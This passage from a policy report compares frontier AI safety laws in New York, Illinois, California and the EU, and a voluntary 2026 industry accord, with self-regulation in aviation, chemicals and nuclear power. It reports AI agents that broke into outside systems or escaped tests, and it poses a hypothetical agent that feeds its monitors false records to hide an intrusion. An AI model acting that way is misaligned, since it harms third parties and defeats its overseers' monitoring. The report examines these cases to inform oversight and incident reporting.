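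A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the office's costs. The statement mainly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts. The requirement resembles a licence, but the act gives the office no power to reject a filing because a model is dangerous. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which a large developer could easily afford.

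Illinois went further by requiring audits. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Like New York, Illinois requires a disclosure statement and incident reports within 72 hours. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but its framework and audit requirements start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

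The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year, starting in 2028. It also sets several rules that the accord's one sentence on auditors leaves out. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor must have technical expertise and gets access to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

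One weakness of the accord remains. The auditor checks whether the company has followed the law and its own framework, so a developer with an undemanding framework could pass. But customers could read the framework and the audit together and see how little the company had promised.

In all three states, every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, but the penalties apply only to large frontier developers. A start-up with $400 million in revenue that hid an incident would break the law without facing these penalties. Wilson Sonsini notes that the New York and Illinois laws also expressly rule out private lawsuits over violations.

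Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three laws a de facto national standard, since frontier developers offer their models everywhere. A company will probably follow the strictest version of each duty nationwide, since it would gain little from keeping a slower reporting procedure for California.

### Who checks the auditors

On September 9, 2026, Newsom signed two bills about auditors. Neither requires a developer to hire one.

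SB 813 requires California's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by January 1, 2028, for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must consider their technical staff, methods and conflicts of interest, and have a procedure for suspending or removing them. The final text, reprinted in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), also requires the agency to convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The statute thus creates the kind of body that the White House was reportedly considering in May. The agency must report the groups' findings to the legislature, and it publishes the final criteria itself.

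SB 813 gives developers a modest reason to use these auditors. If someone sues a company over harm from its AI, an audit under a standard the agency has identified counts as relevant evidence but does not settle the case. The accord left open whether a good audit protects a company in court, and SB 813 answers that question for California.

The other bill, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. From January 1, 2029, nobody may sell or conduct an audit the bill covers without registering, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors may not seek or accept a job with a company while taking part in its audit. An earlier version barred such jobs for 12 months afterwards. Without that rule, auditors can still hope for a job with the company soon after the audit ends.

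The Illinois and California timelines are poorly aligned, because the first Illinois audits of frontier developers are due a year before California opens its register of auditors. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that she expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit". DLA Piper (2026) reports that Virginia has ordered a study of a similar verification scheme.

### The EU AI Act

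The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. They must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, have a policy for obeying copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source developers are exempt from some of these requirements.

The act adds duties for models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can also designate smaller models, and a developer can argue that a larger one does not belong in the category. Developers must test these models, including by red-teaming, and assess and reduce the risks. They must also protect the models against theft and report serious incidents "without undue delay".

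The EU AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose AI models began on August 2, 2025, though models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission's AI Office supervises compliance, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2, 2026. The Commission can also demand documents, examine the model itself, and order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A company can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice.

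| Law | Who has the main duties | Deadline for incidents | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | 15 days | Attorney general | $1 million per violation | January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | 72 hours | Attorney general; state office for filings | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | January 1, 2027 |
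| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | 72 hours | Attorney general; emergency agency for filings | Same as New York | January 1, 2027; framework and audits a year later |
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models, with more duties above 10²⁵ operations | "Without undue delay" | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2, 2025; fines a year later |

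For a company with annual revenue of $2 billion, the maximum fine is 0.05% of that revenue in California and 3% in the EU, which is 60 times as much. California would have to prove many separate violations to impose a comparable fine.

### A code that companies helped to write

The AI Act's duties are broad. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on July 10, 2025, details what "assess and reduce" means in practice. Independent experts chaired its four working groups, and about a thousand people from companies, universities, civil society and governments took part. Model developers also had separate workshops with the chairs.

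This was a working group doing design work, with two safeguards that Washington's August framework lacked. First, the experts wrote the text, so companies could argue for changes but not make them. Second, the Commission published three drafts, so critics could see and object when the third moved large-scale discrimination from the risks that every signatory had to assess to an optional list.

A developer that declines to sign the code must still obey the act and show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. Signing is therefore voluntary in a narrower sense than joining the American testing scheme, where a company that stays out has no remaining duty. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

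That chapter is much more specific than the act. It requires signatories to examine four dangers in particular: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must normally bring in outside evaluators and give the AI Office a report on each model around the time of its release. The chapter also sets deadlines that define "undue delay". Signatories have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health or property.

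The code is evidence that companies can help write demanding rules, at least when a law already imposes requirements and officials can reject a weak draft. It is weaker evidence of what the same companies would write without such a law.

### One case under four regimes

Suppose an American developer with $2 billion in annual revenue trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and plans to sell it in California and Europe. Its own testers find that the model is very good at breaking into computers. On March 1, 2027, during another test, an agent running on the model breaks into a real company's system and copies some customer records. Nobody is hurt, and repairs cost $300,000. The developer's staff discover the break-in on March 11, before the model's release.

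If the 2023 order were still in force, the model would be at twice the reporting threshold, so the developer would have to report to the Commerce Department. The hacking ability would certainly belong in that report, but the break-in might not, unless the break-in was part of the red-team results. Under the rule Commerce proposed in 2024, officials would already have learned of the training plans from a quarterly notice. They could not have stopped the release, but an executive who wilfully withheld the report would have risked jail.

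The voluntary arrangements of 2026 ask more of developers than formal regulation does, but make less of it mandatory. The developer could let the NSA test the model and, if the agency designated the model, give the government up to 30 days' access before the trusted partners received it. If the developer had signed the accord, it would have promised controls against this kind of intrusion. The task force's October statement would have it report the break-in immediately, but that demand has no statutory force. The arrangements give nobody the power to stop the release, though Commerce could try another letter like the one that shut down Fable 5. A developer that stayed silent about the break-in would face no fixed penalty, but it might face such a letter, or an FTC case if it had lied to customers.

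California's law is the most surprising case, because the developer probably would not have to report the break-in. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Two of them, tampering with or stealing a model's weights and losing control of a model, count only if they result in death or bodily injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which most naturally means harm on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

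If the agent had sent its monitors false records to hide the intrusion, the fourth category might apply, and the developer would then have until March 26 to tell the Office of Emergency Services. New York and Illinois define these incidents the same way but would require a report by March 14 if the evidence was already clear on the day of discovery. Even without an incident report, California officials should get a summary of any assessment of the hacking risk from internal use. The public would get a summary when the model went on sale.

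The model's training used 20 times the EU Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, so the developer should have notified the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the run would pass it. The developer would also have to assess the model's hacking ability and reduce the risk. The break-in is harder to classify, because the act's definition of a serious incident requires consequences such as serious harm to health or property, major disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The theft of customer records might count as the last of these.

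The act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. But under the Commission's guidelines, a model's life begins with its main training run, so lawyers could argue about whether the duty to report had begun. A developer that had signed the code would be wise to report by March 16, the five-day deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach.

| | 2023 order (revoked) | Voluntary arrangements of 2026 | California SB 53 | EU AI Act |
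|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking ability | Must report test results | May offer the model for testing | Summary of any internal-use risk assessment; public summary at release | Must notify the model, then assess and reduce the risk |
| Break-in | Not clearly covered | Task force expects a report | Probably not reportable | Arguably reportable |
| To whom | Commerce Department | NSA and other agencies for tests; task force for incidents | Office of Emergency Services | Commission's AI Office |
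| By when | Quarterly notices under the proposed rule, then answers within 30 days | Tests up to 30 days before partners get access; incidents "immediately" | Summaries about every three months; March 26 if the break-in qualifies | Notification within two weeks; incident by March 16 under the code |
| Who can stop the release | Nobody | Nobody under the scheme; Commerce might try export controls | Nobody | Commission |
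| Cost of silence | Up to $10,000, a year in jail or both | No set penalty; risk of informal pressure | Up to $1 million if a report was due | Up to $60 million if a duty applied |

Other laws may apply to the break-in, such as those that make a hacked company tell its customers about stolen data. But of these four regimes, the one that most clearly demands a report has no power to enforce it. The state legislatures set a high bar to avoid many trivial reports, which excluded near misses, even though these can warn other developers before anyone gets hurt. The real break-ins of 2026 killed nobody and caused no catastrophic damage, so most of them probably fell outside SB 53 too. A legislature could fix this by adding unauthorised access to outside systems to the definition.

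Of the four regimes, only the EU's includes an express power to stop a release. The American state laws, like the voluntary scheme, have no such express power, but they add a duty that stays the same when officials change and a penalty that a court must approve.

### State law and federal law

The Trump administration and its allies in Congress have tried several times to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a budget bill's ten-year ban on enforcing such laws. That December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* explains that the order does not itself override any state law, so companies should assume that the California and New York requirements still apply. Only Congress, a court or an agency with authority from Congress could displace them.

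The Justice Department has since joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado, according to Pillsbury (2026). That case concerns an algorithmic discrimination law, so a win for xAI would not automatically threaten the frontier laws. Pillsbury also describes a bipartisan draft bill from early June that would have suspended certain state AI laws and created a federal framework. DLA Piper describes what appears to be the same draft, the Great American AI Act, which would have required large developers to hire federally licensed auditors. Companies would thus have faced a single, stricter audit system instead of several state regimes.

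The state laws already contain a gentler solution. California can designate a federal law, regulation or even a guidance document as equivalent to its own rules on incident reporting. A developer that chooses the federal route must then follow the federal document or be in violation of state law. If the task force's reporting system produced written standards as strict as California's, the state could give them legal force even though the federal government had intended them to be voluntary. New York's law has a similar provision, while Illinois would also require an equivalent audit.

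On September 9, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. It had a practical reason to want them, since two more state laws were due to start in January. Yet 20 days later its president signed the accord, which does not commit the company to support any law. Whether OpenAI supports a particular bill with penalties will be a better test of its position.

In October, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, made a narrower proposal that would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, 2026). A computing threshold does not give officials this information. Two developers might each use 10²⁶ operations, one with people directing every experiment and the other with AI agents doing most of the research. The second could improve its models faster than officials expected,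 and its staff might understand less about how the new model was developed.

The same subject has entered the main federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Lori Trahan wrote with the Republican Jay Obernolte. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), Trahan is reworking it to require disclosures and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. The new version would also expand incident reporting and override only less strict state laws. If Congress set a five-day reporting deadline, it would replace California's 15-day deadline but not New York's 72-hour one. This would raise the minimum everywhere without giving companies the single national rule that many want. Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes.

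Trahan's party will soon be better placed to pass it. Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. But most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, and Trump can veto any that pass. To override a veto with every member voting, Democrats would need 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. A binding law before 2029 therefore depends on Republican support or Trump's consent.

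Two Republicans have written or led AI safety efforts with Democrats: Obernolte on the FRONTIER Act, and Nathaniel Moran of Texas as a co-chair of the new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House. The caucus already has more than two dozen members and wants to help write AI bills and examine the causes of serious incidents as they happen. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has proposed mandatory incident reports, liability rules and a government power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. The power to halt deployment would go beyond the three state laws and would be the hardest part to get past Trump.

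Congressional investigations do not need the president's signature. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats and outside groups want to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents. From January, committee chairs will be able to subpoena company records and question executives under oath. They could also demand the unpublished testing framework, though the White House might resist. It is unclear which committee would lead. Hakeem Jeffries, the expected speaker, has not ruled out a special panel on AI, but some incoming chairs are lobbying against one to protect their own committees' authority.

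The states may act sooner. Democrats will hold 30 governorships after the election and have gained full control of six more state governments, where no Republican governor or chamber can block a bill modelled on the Illinois law.

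## Whether such groups work: arguments and evidence

Supporters of working groups think companies and officials can make AI safer by cooperating, without a statute like the one in Illinois. Critics expect companies to use the cooperation to avoid such statutes. Both sides are predicting how companies behave when nobody can punish them for breaking a promise. AI and three older industries provide some evidence about this.

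### The case for working groups

Supporters of working groups argue first that most of the people who understand a frontier model work for its developer, so officials who write rules without them may require tests that reveal little. Anthropic's break-ins, for example, became known only through the company's own records.

A working group can also change a procedure at its next meeting, whereas statutes become outdated. California's 2025 law still uses the computing threshold from the 2023 order, and the first Illinois audits are not due until 2028. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) criticise voluntary schemes in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, but accept that such schemes let companies try different methods and pursue goals other than minimising legal risk.

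The argument about candour comes mainly from aviation. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airlines, prefers to correct honest mistakes without punishing them, reasoning that operators who fear punishment will hide their mistakes (FAA, 2016). *Out Front on Airline Safety* (FAA, 2018) describes an airline crew that landed on a taxiway instead of the runway in 2017. The crew reported it voluntarily and told investigators that they had seen only the taxiway lights. A flooded electrical box had put out the runway lights, and the report let the airport deal with the hazard before it confused another crew.

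Finally, supporters worry about China. In Paris in 2025, Vance warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry", according to The Indian Express. Kupor said in his October interview with CNBC, reported by MeriTalk, that if the United States slowed down, its adversaries would not. This is a good argument against a 90-day wait before every release, but a much weaker one against a duty to report a break-in within 72 hours, which takes little time away from research. Informal oversight can cause delays too, as the shutdown of Fable 5 showed. Competition with China is therefore a reason to keep duties light, but not necessarily voluntary.

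### The case against

Regulatory capture is the tendency of an overseer to serve the interests of those it oversees. Even without bribery, officials who rely on companies for information may come to see problems as the companies do, and some hope to work for them later. In a working group, the companies also help write the procedures they will have to follow.

*Incumbent Advantage*, an opinion newsletter from AI Central, applies this argument to the accord. The signatories already had safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight, so the four layers required little new work from them. If Congress later made the layers mandatory, smaller rivals and developers of open-weight models would have to build them from scratch. The newsletter adds that Ferguson, the FTC chairman, has described the big developers' safety campaign as a way to lock out competitors.

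Other critics fear nearly the opposite, that the companies will write rules too weak to restrain anyone. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the accord leaves developers free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The evidence so far better supports this worry, because the accord does not define its main terms and the state laws show that legislators can spare small firms most of the duties.

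A second objection is that the public has no part in the discussions. The White House kept the August testing framework private, and Semafor warned that this could leave companies that were not briefed with a complicated choice about whether to join. Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked* quotes the psychologist Gary Marcus, who called the accord an agreement "not to give the public a voice". Hospitals and small banks that would suffer from an AI-enabled cyberattack did not help write the promises meant to prevent one.

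Critics also expect voluntary commitments to weaken under competition. A developer that delays a model for extra tests bears all the losses from the delay, while its rivals share the benefit if the public comes to trust AI more. Each company therefore has a reason to leave such testing to the others, which economists call free riding.

A former negotiator for the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign investments for security risks, argues in Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that nobody could prove a company had broken the accord's promise on the four layers. The committee's own agreements with companies have to be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. In the accord, the signatories only "believe" that each company "should" adopt the layers, and the negotiator writes that a government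 lawyer would strike out both words. The signatories use the stronger "will" for their promise to hold regular meetings.

A voluntary agreement may also delay a law by letting politicians cite the agreement as a reason not to pass one. Nautilus notes that Amodei had called for regulation of all American frontier developers about two weeks before he signed the accord. He wanted compulsory transparency, outside audits and evaluators permanently based inside the companies. The accord contains a weaker version of the audits and nothing about slowing development. It is too early to tell whether the accord has delayed a law, since Trump already opposed one.

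### A step towards law

Some people see voluntary schemes as a trial period. Zuckerberg called the accord "a start" and said it was not the only thing the companies would ever do, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, although the task force discussed no new laws at its first meeting.

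On this view, companies try out a duty, officials learn whether it is practical, and a legislature then makes the useful parts compulsory. Something like this happened in 2023. In July, companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House and said they intended to follow them until regulations on the same issues came into force. In October, Biden's executive order required some of them to report the results of their safety tests.

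Legislators can learn from voluntary testing only if someone records the results and shares them with legislators. The secrecy around the August framework is a problem even for people who accept such testing as a first stage, because Congress cannot easily turn an unpublished procedure into a good law.

The disagreement is largely about four factual questions: whether companies keep promises that nobody can enforce, whether members of a voluntary scheme become safer faster than they would have anyway, whether people report more mistakes when they do not expect punishment, and whether a voluntary scheme leads to a law or takes its place. The best evidence concerns the first two.

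### The 2023 commitments

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House commitments in July 2023. Eight more, including Nvidia, followed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The eight commitments included red-teaming new models, sharing information about dangers, protecting unreleased weights and rewarding outsiders who reported flaws.

Wang and colleagues divided the text into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on each, making 480 decisions. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers independently scored every case and agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team discussed the rest. The team blames much of the disagreement on vague wording. For instance, it is hard to say what a company must do to "protect children".

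Scores averaged 53% and ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. Of the six companies that signed the 2026 accord, Anthropic scored 80%, Google 77%, Meta 67% and Nvidia 50%, while xAI had not signed the 2023 commitments. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Companies that already cared about safety may have been more likely to join, so this difference does not show that the association improved its members' conduct.

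Companies did best on promises that suited their business. All 16 published what their models could do, which also helps to promote them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through their testing agreements with the AI Safety Institute. Membership in a forum for sharing information was a poor guide to what companies actually exchanged. Every company got a point for membership because all of them belonged to the institute's consortium, but only seven could show that any forum they belonged to shared information about risks.

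Protection of model weights had the lowest average score. The study reports it as 17% in one place and 23% in another because it gives Palantir a zero in the text and full marks in the detailed table. Both figures are low, but security teams have good reasons not to publish their methods.

The study's main limitation is that a zero means only that the researchers found no public proof. The company may still have kept its promise, and only one of the eight commitments required publication. Some scores may also be too high, because most companies did well on labelling AI-generated images and sound even though half of the 16 had no models that produced either. The study also can't show how much the commitments changed companies' behaviour, because it has no scores from before July 2023 and no comparison with companies that never signed. OpenAI, for example, might have red-teamed its models without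 making any commitment.

Nobody appears to have published a similar scoring of the 2026 accord, and its first deadlines have not yet passed. Such a study would be harder, since the former negotiator considers the accord less detailed than the 2023 commitments. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report on what they did about each part of a commitment six months after making it, which for the accord would be the end of March 2027.

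### Airlines

Supporters of cooperation would most like AI to follow the example of the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST). The FAA and the aviation industry formed it in 1997. Two commissions had recommended that year that the national accident rate be cut by 80% within ten years, according to GAO, Congress's audit agency.

CAST looks for dangers before they cause a crash. Much of its information comes from a database of safety data that airlines contribute voluntarily. By 2018, the contributors accounted for 99% of US commercial airline operations. CAST uses the data to choose a risk and design a remedy, which airlines adopt voluntarily, and then checks whether the remedy worked. For example, the data showed that pilots were beginning to ignore a device that warns them when they fly too close to the ground, because it gave too many false alarms. CAST developed two changes to reduce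 these alarms, and pilots then reported fewer of them. Its members had adopted more than 100 such remedies by 2018.

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) measures fatality risk in full planeloads. A crash that kills everyone aboard counts as one, and a crash that kills a quarter of them counts as 0.25. CAST's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) divides the American total by type of accident, such as loss of control in flight. It counts 65 accidents over those 23 years but only 13.9 planeloads, so most of the accidents must have killed few people or nobody. The measure helps the team concentrate on the types of accident that kill the most people, which are not always the most common.

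The FAA says that fatality risk in American commercial aviation fell by 83% from 1998 to 2008, and gives part of the credit to new aircraft, regulations and other activities. Flying was also becoming safer without the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST). *Steady Improvement* (Werfelman, 2024) reports that the worldwide risk of dying on a scheduled passenger flight has fallen by about half in every decade for 50 years. The figures come from a study led by Arnold Barnett of MIT, who puts the decline at about 7% a year (ScienceBlog, *Airline safety continues to improve, new MIT study shows*).

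An 83% fall in ten years is about 16% a year, more than twice Barnett's rate. So CAST may well have helped, but the comparison is rough. Barnett's figures cover the whole world, and the American figure depends heavily on the years chosen, because the average is 0.6 planeloads a year and a single crash that kills everyone aboard exceeds that. Nearly every American airline took part, so there is no similar group outside the scheme to compare them with.

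CAST is less voluntary than it sounds. FAA inspectors check whether an airline has considered the risks that CAST identified, and they may watch it more closely if it has not. Since 2018 the FAA has also required every scheduled airline to have a formal system for finding and managing risks. The agency is lenient about honest mistakes but takes legal action over recklessness, and it can revoke an airline's right to operate.

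The FAA's cooperation with industry has also gone wrong. The agency let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Congressional investigators later concluded that Boeing had withheld crucial information and that the FAA's oversight had been grossly insufficient. Both crashes involved foreign airlines, so CAST's American figures do not include them.

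### Chemicals

The best statistical evidence comes from the chemical industry, because many companies stayed outside its scheme and can be compared with those that joined. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole industry. The main American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt.

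King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, describe ten principles and more than 100 management practices, covering matters such as pollution and emergency planning. The practices told companies what to do but not what results to achieve. A company had to reduce its waste, for example, but could choose by how much. Each year it assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the rules, but it had never done so.

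To find out whether the programme worked, King and Lenox used pollution reports that factories must file with the federal government. They studied 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Since a pound of one chemical can be far more dangerous than a pound of another, they weighted each by its reportable quantity, the size of an accidental release that requires emergency action:

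weighted emissions = sum of (pounds released ÷ reportable quantity) over all chemicals

The reportable quantity is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. King and Lenox then compared each factory's emissions with what they would expect for its size and type of production.

Companies that polluted more than others in their type of business were more likely to be members. In one statistical model, members also improved more slowly than non-members. In another, which compared each company with itself over time, membership made no significant difference, but few companies joined or left during the period, so this comparison relied on few cases. King and Lenox are fairly confident that the programme did not speed up its members' progress, but less sure that it slowed them down.

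Companies choose whether to join Responsible Care, which makes its effect on pollution hard to isolate. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to address this problem by using facts about a company's other factories to predict its membership. Suppose local pressure makes Dow Chemical clean up a factory in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care then becomes cheaper for Dow as a whole, but the pressure does not directly change emissions at Dow's factory in Louisiana. If the Louisiana factory becomes cleaner, membership is a more plausible cause. The method assumes that Dow does not copy its New Jersey improvements in Louisiana.

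The study covered 2,735 factories from 1988 to 2001. Members' factories did not reduce their pollution relative to similar factories outside the programme. In several versions of the analysis, membership raised toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee by 7–9%. The average factory was cutting this pollution by about 6% a year, so joining would have cancelled roughly a year of progress.

These studies measured only routine emissions, although accidents are closer to what worries people about AI. The whole industry's weighted emissions also fell by nearly half during the period King and Lenox examined. But the studies give good reason to doubt that a code without penalties or outside checks will change its members' behaviour. The association began requiring outside certification in 2002, and the trade magazine Chemical Processing later called the programme's compulsory compliance and audits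 "remarkable". Neither study covers those years, so they don't show whether the audits reduced pollution.

Like the early version of Responsible Care, the accord describes practices rather than results and was a response to public distrust. According to Nash, who studies such codes, trade associations tend to adopt them in industries that the public considers untrustworthy or unsafe. King and Lenox warn that a chemical company worried mainly about its industry's reputation can improve public relations instead of cutting pollution. Zuckerberg described the basic idea of the accord as giving the public and customers confidence in the technology, an aim that an AI company could pursue with better controls or with better advertising.

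### Nuclear power

American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. INPO inspects its members' plants, grades them and discusses the grades privately with the companies' chief executives. The members know that a serious accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them.

King and Lenox report that Joseph Rees, who wrote a detailed study of INPO in 1994, judged it highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. They note that INPO had several advantages over Responsible Care. It had fewer members, and government regulation limited competition between them, so a company that spent more on safety was less likely to lose customers to a cheaper rival.

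INPO also had the Nuclear Regulatory Commission behind it, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO twice showed the commission its assessment of a plant. The commission then inspected the plant, and in one case ordered a shutdown. A chief executive who received a bad grade therefore had reason to fear regulatory action as well as embarrassment.

The evidence for INPO's success is weaker than the evidence for Responsible Care's failure. Rees's work is a case study of one industry, and the commission was tightening its own rules after Three Mile Island, which could explain some of the improvement. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger observe that a programme's effect is difficult to isolate when almost every company in an industry joins at the same time.

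### Which conditions hold for frontier AI

King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company but have no stake in its success. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, published by the Tuck School of Business, King adds that effective programmes have a forum where members can negotiate new rules. The three older industries differed on several of these points.

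| Condition | Airlines | Nuclear power | Chemicals before 2002 | Frontier AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared data on accidents and near misses | Yes | Yes, among members | Public data on emissions, which the law required | Partly |
| Agreed measure of results | Fatality risk | Grades for each plant | None in the code | None |
| Checks by outsiders | FAA inspectors | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | None required | Auditors that companies hire |
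| Regulator in reserve | Yes | Yes | Yes for pollution law, but not for the code | Partly |
| Penalty for falling short | Closer inspection; loss of the right to operate | Referral to the regulator | Expulsion, never used | None in the accord |

Data sharing has begun, but it mostly concerns software flaws. In July the White House said it would launch the group that the June order had called for to share information about these flaws, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). That group does not tell developers how one another's agents escaped from tests, though the task force's incident-reporting system should eventually do so. So far, outsiders have learned about such accidents mainly from OpenAI and Anthropic.

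The companies also have no common measure of results. They could start with how often an agent breaks into an outside system per 100,000 test runs. Anthropic's first search of its records found about two per 100,000, but it missed a break-in, so the figure depends on how thoroughly a company looks. Airlines do not have this problem with crashes, because everyone notices them. Someone independent would have to check how thoroughly each AI company had looked.

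The signatories must hire auditors by December 31. Those auditors could do this work if the companies gave them full access to test records, but they would be less independent than the FAA's inspectors.

Regulators have some power to step in. The Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, and the European Commission can fine developers and recall models. But Commerce acted without a published standard, whereas nuclear operators can read the rules they must meet.

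The accord itself sets no penalties for signatories and states no way to expel them. Expulsion would do little damage, since Microsoft and Amazon have stayed out without obvious harm. Antitrust law also limits how far competitors can punish one another, so stronger penalties would probably have to come from the government. In California, a large developer that wrote its accord promises into its safety framework could already face a penalty for breaking them.

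Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, explains that free riding arises because the whole industry often bears the cost when self-regulation fails. The accord's small membership is in its favour, because six companies can watch one another more easily than the roughly 180 members of the chemical association could. The six also share a reputation, as the nuclear companies did, because an accident at one could bring stricter rules for all. But they compete far harder than the nuclear companies did, and being first with a new model is worth a great deal.

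Researchers studying the accord will have trouble finding a comparison group, because most of the leading American developers signed on the same day. They could instead compare each company's record before and after September 2026, but the companies would have to search their older test records as carefully as the new ones and publish both sets of figures.
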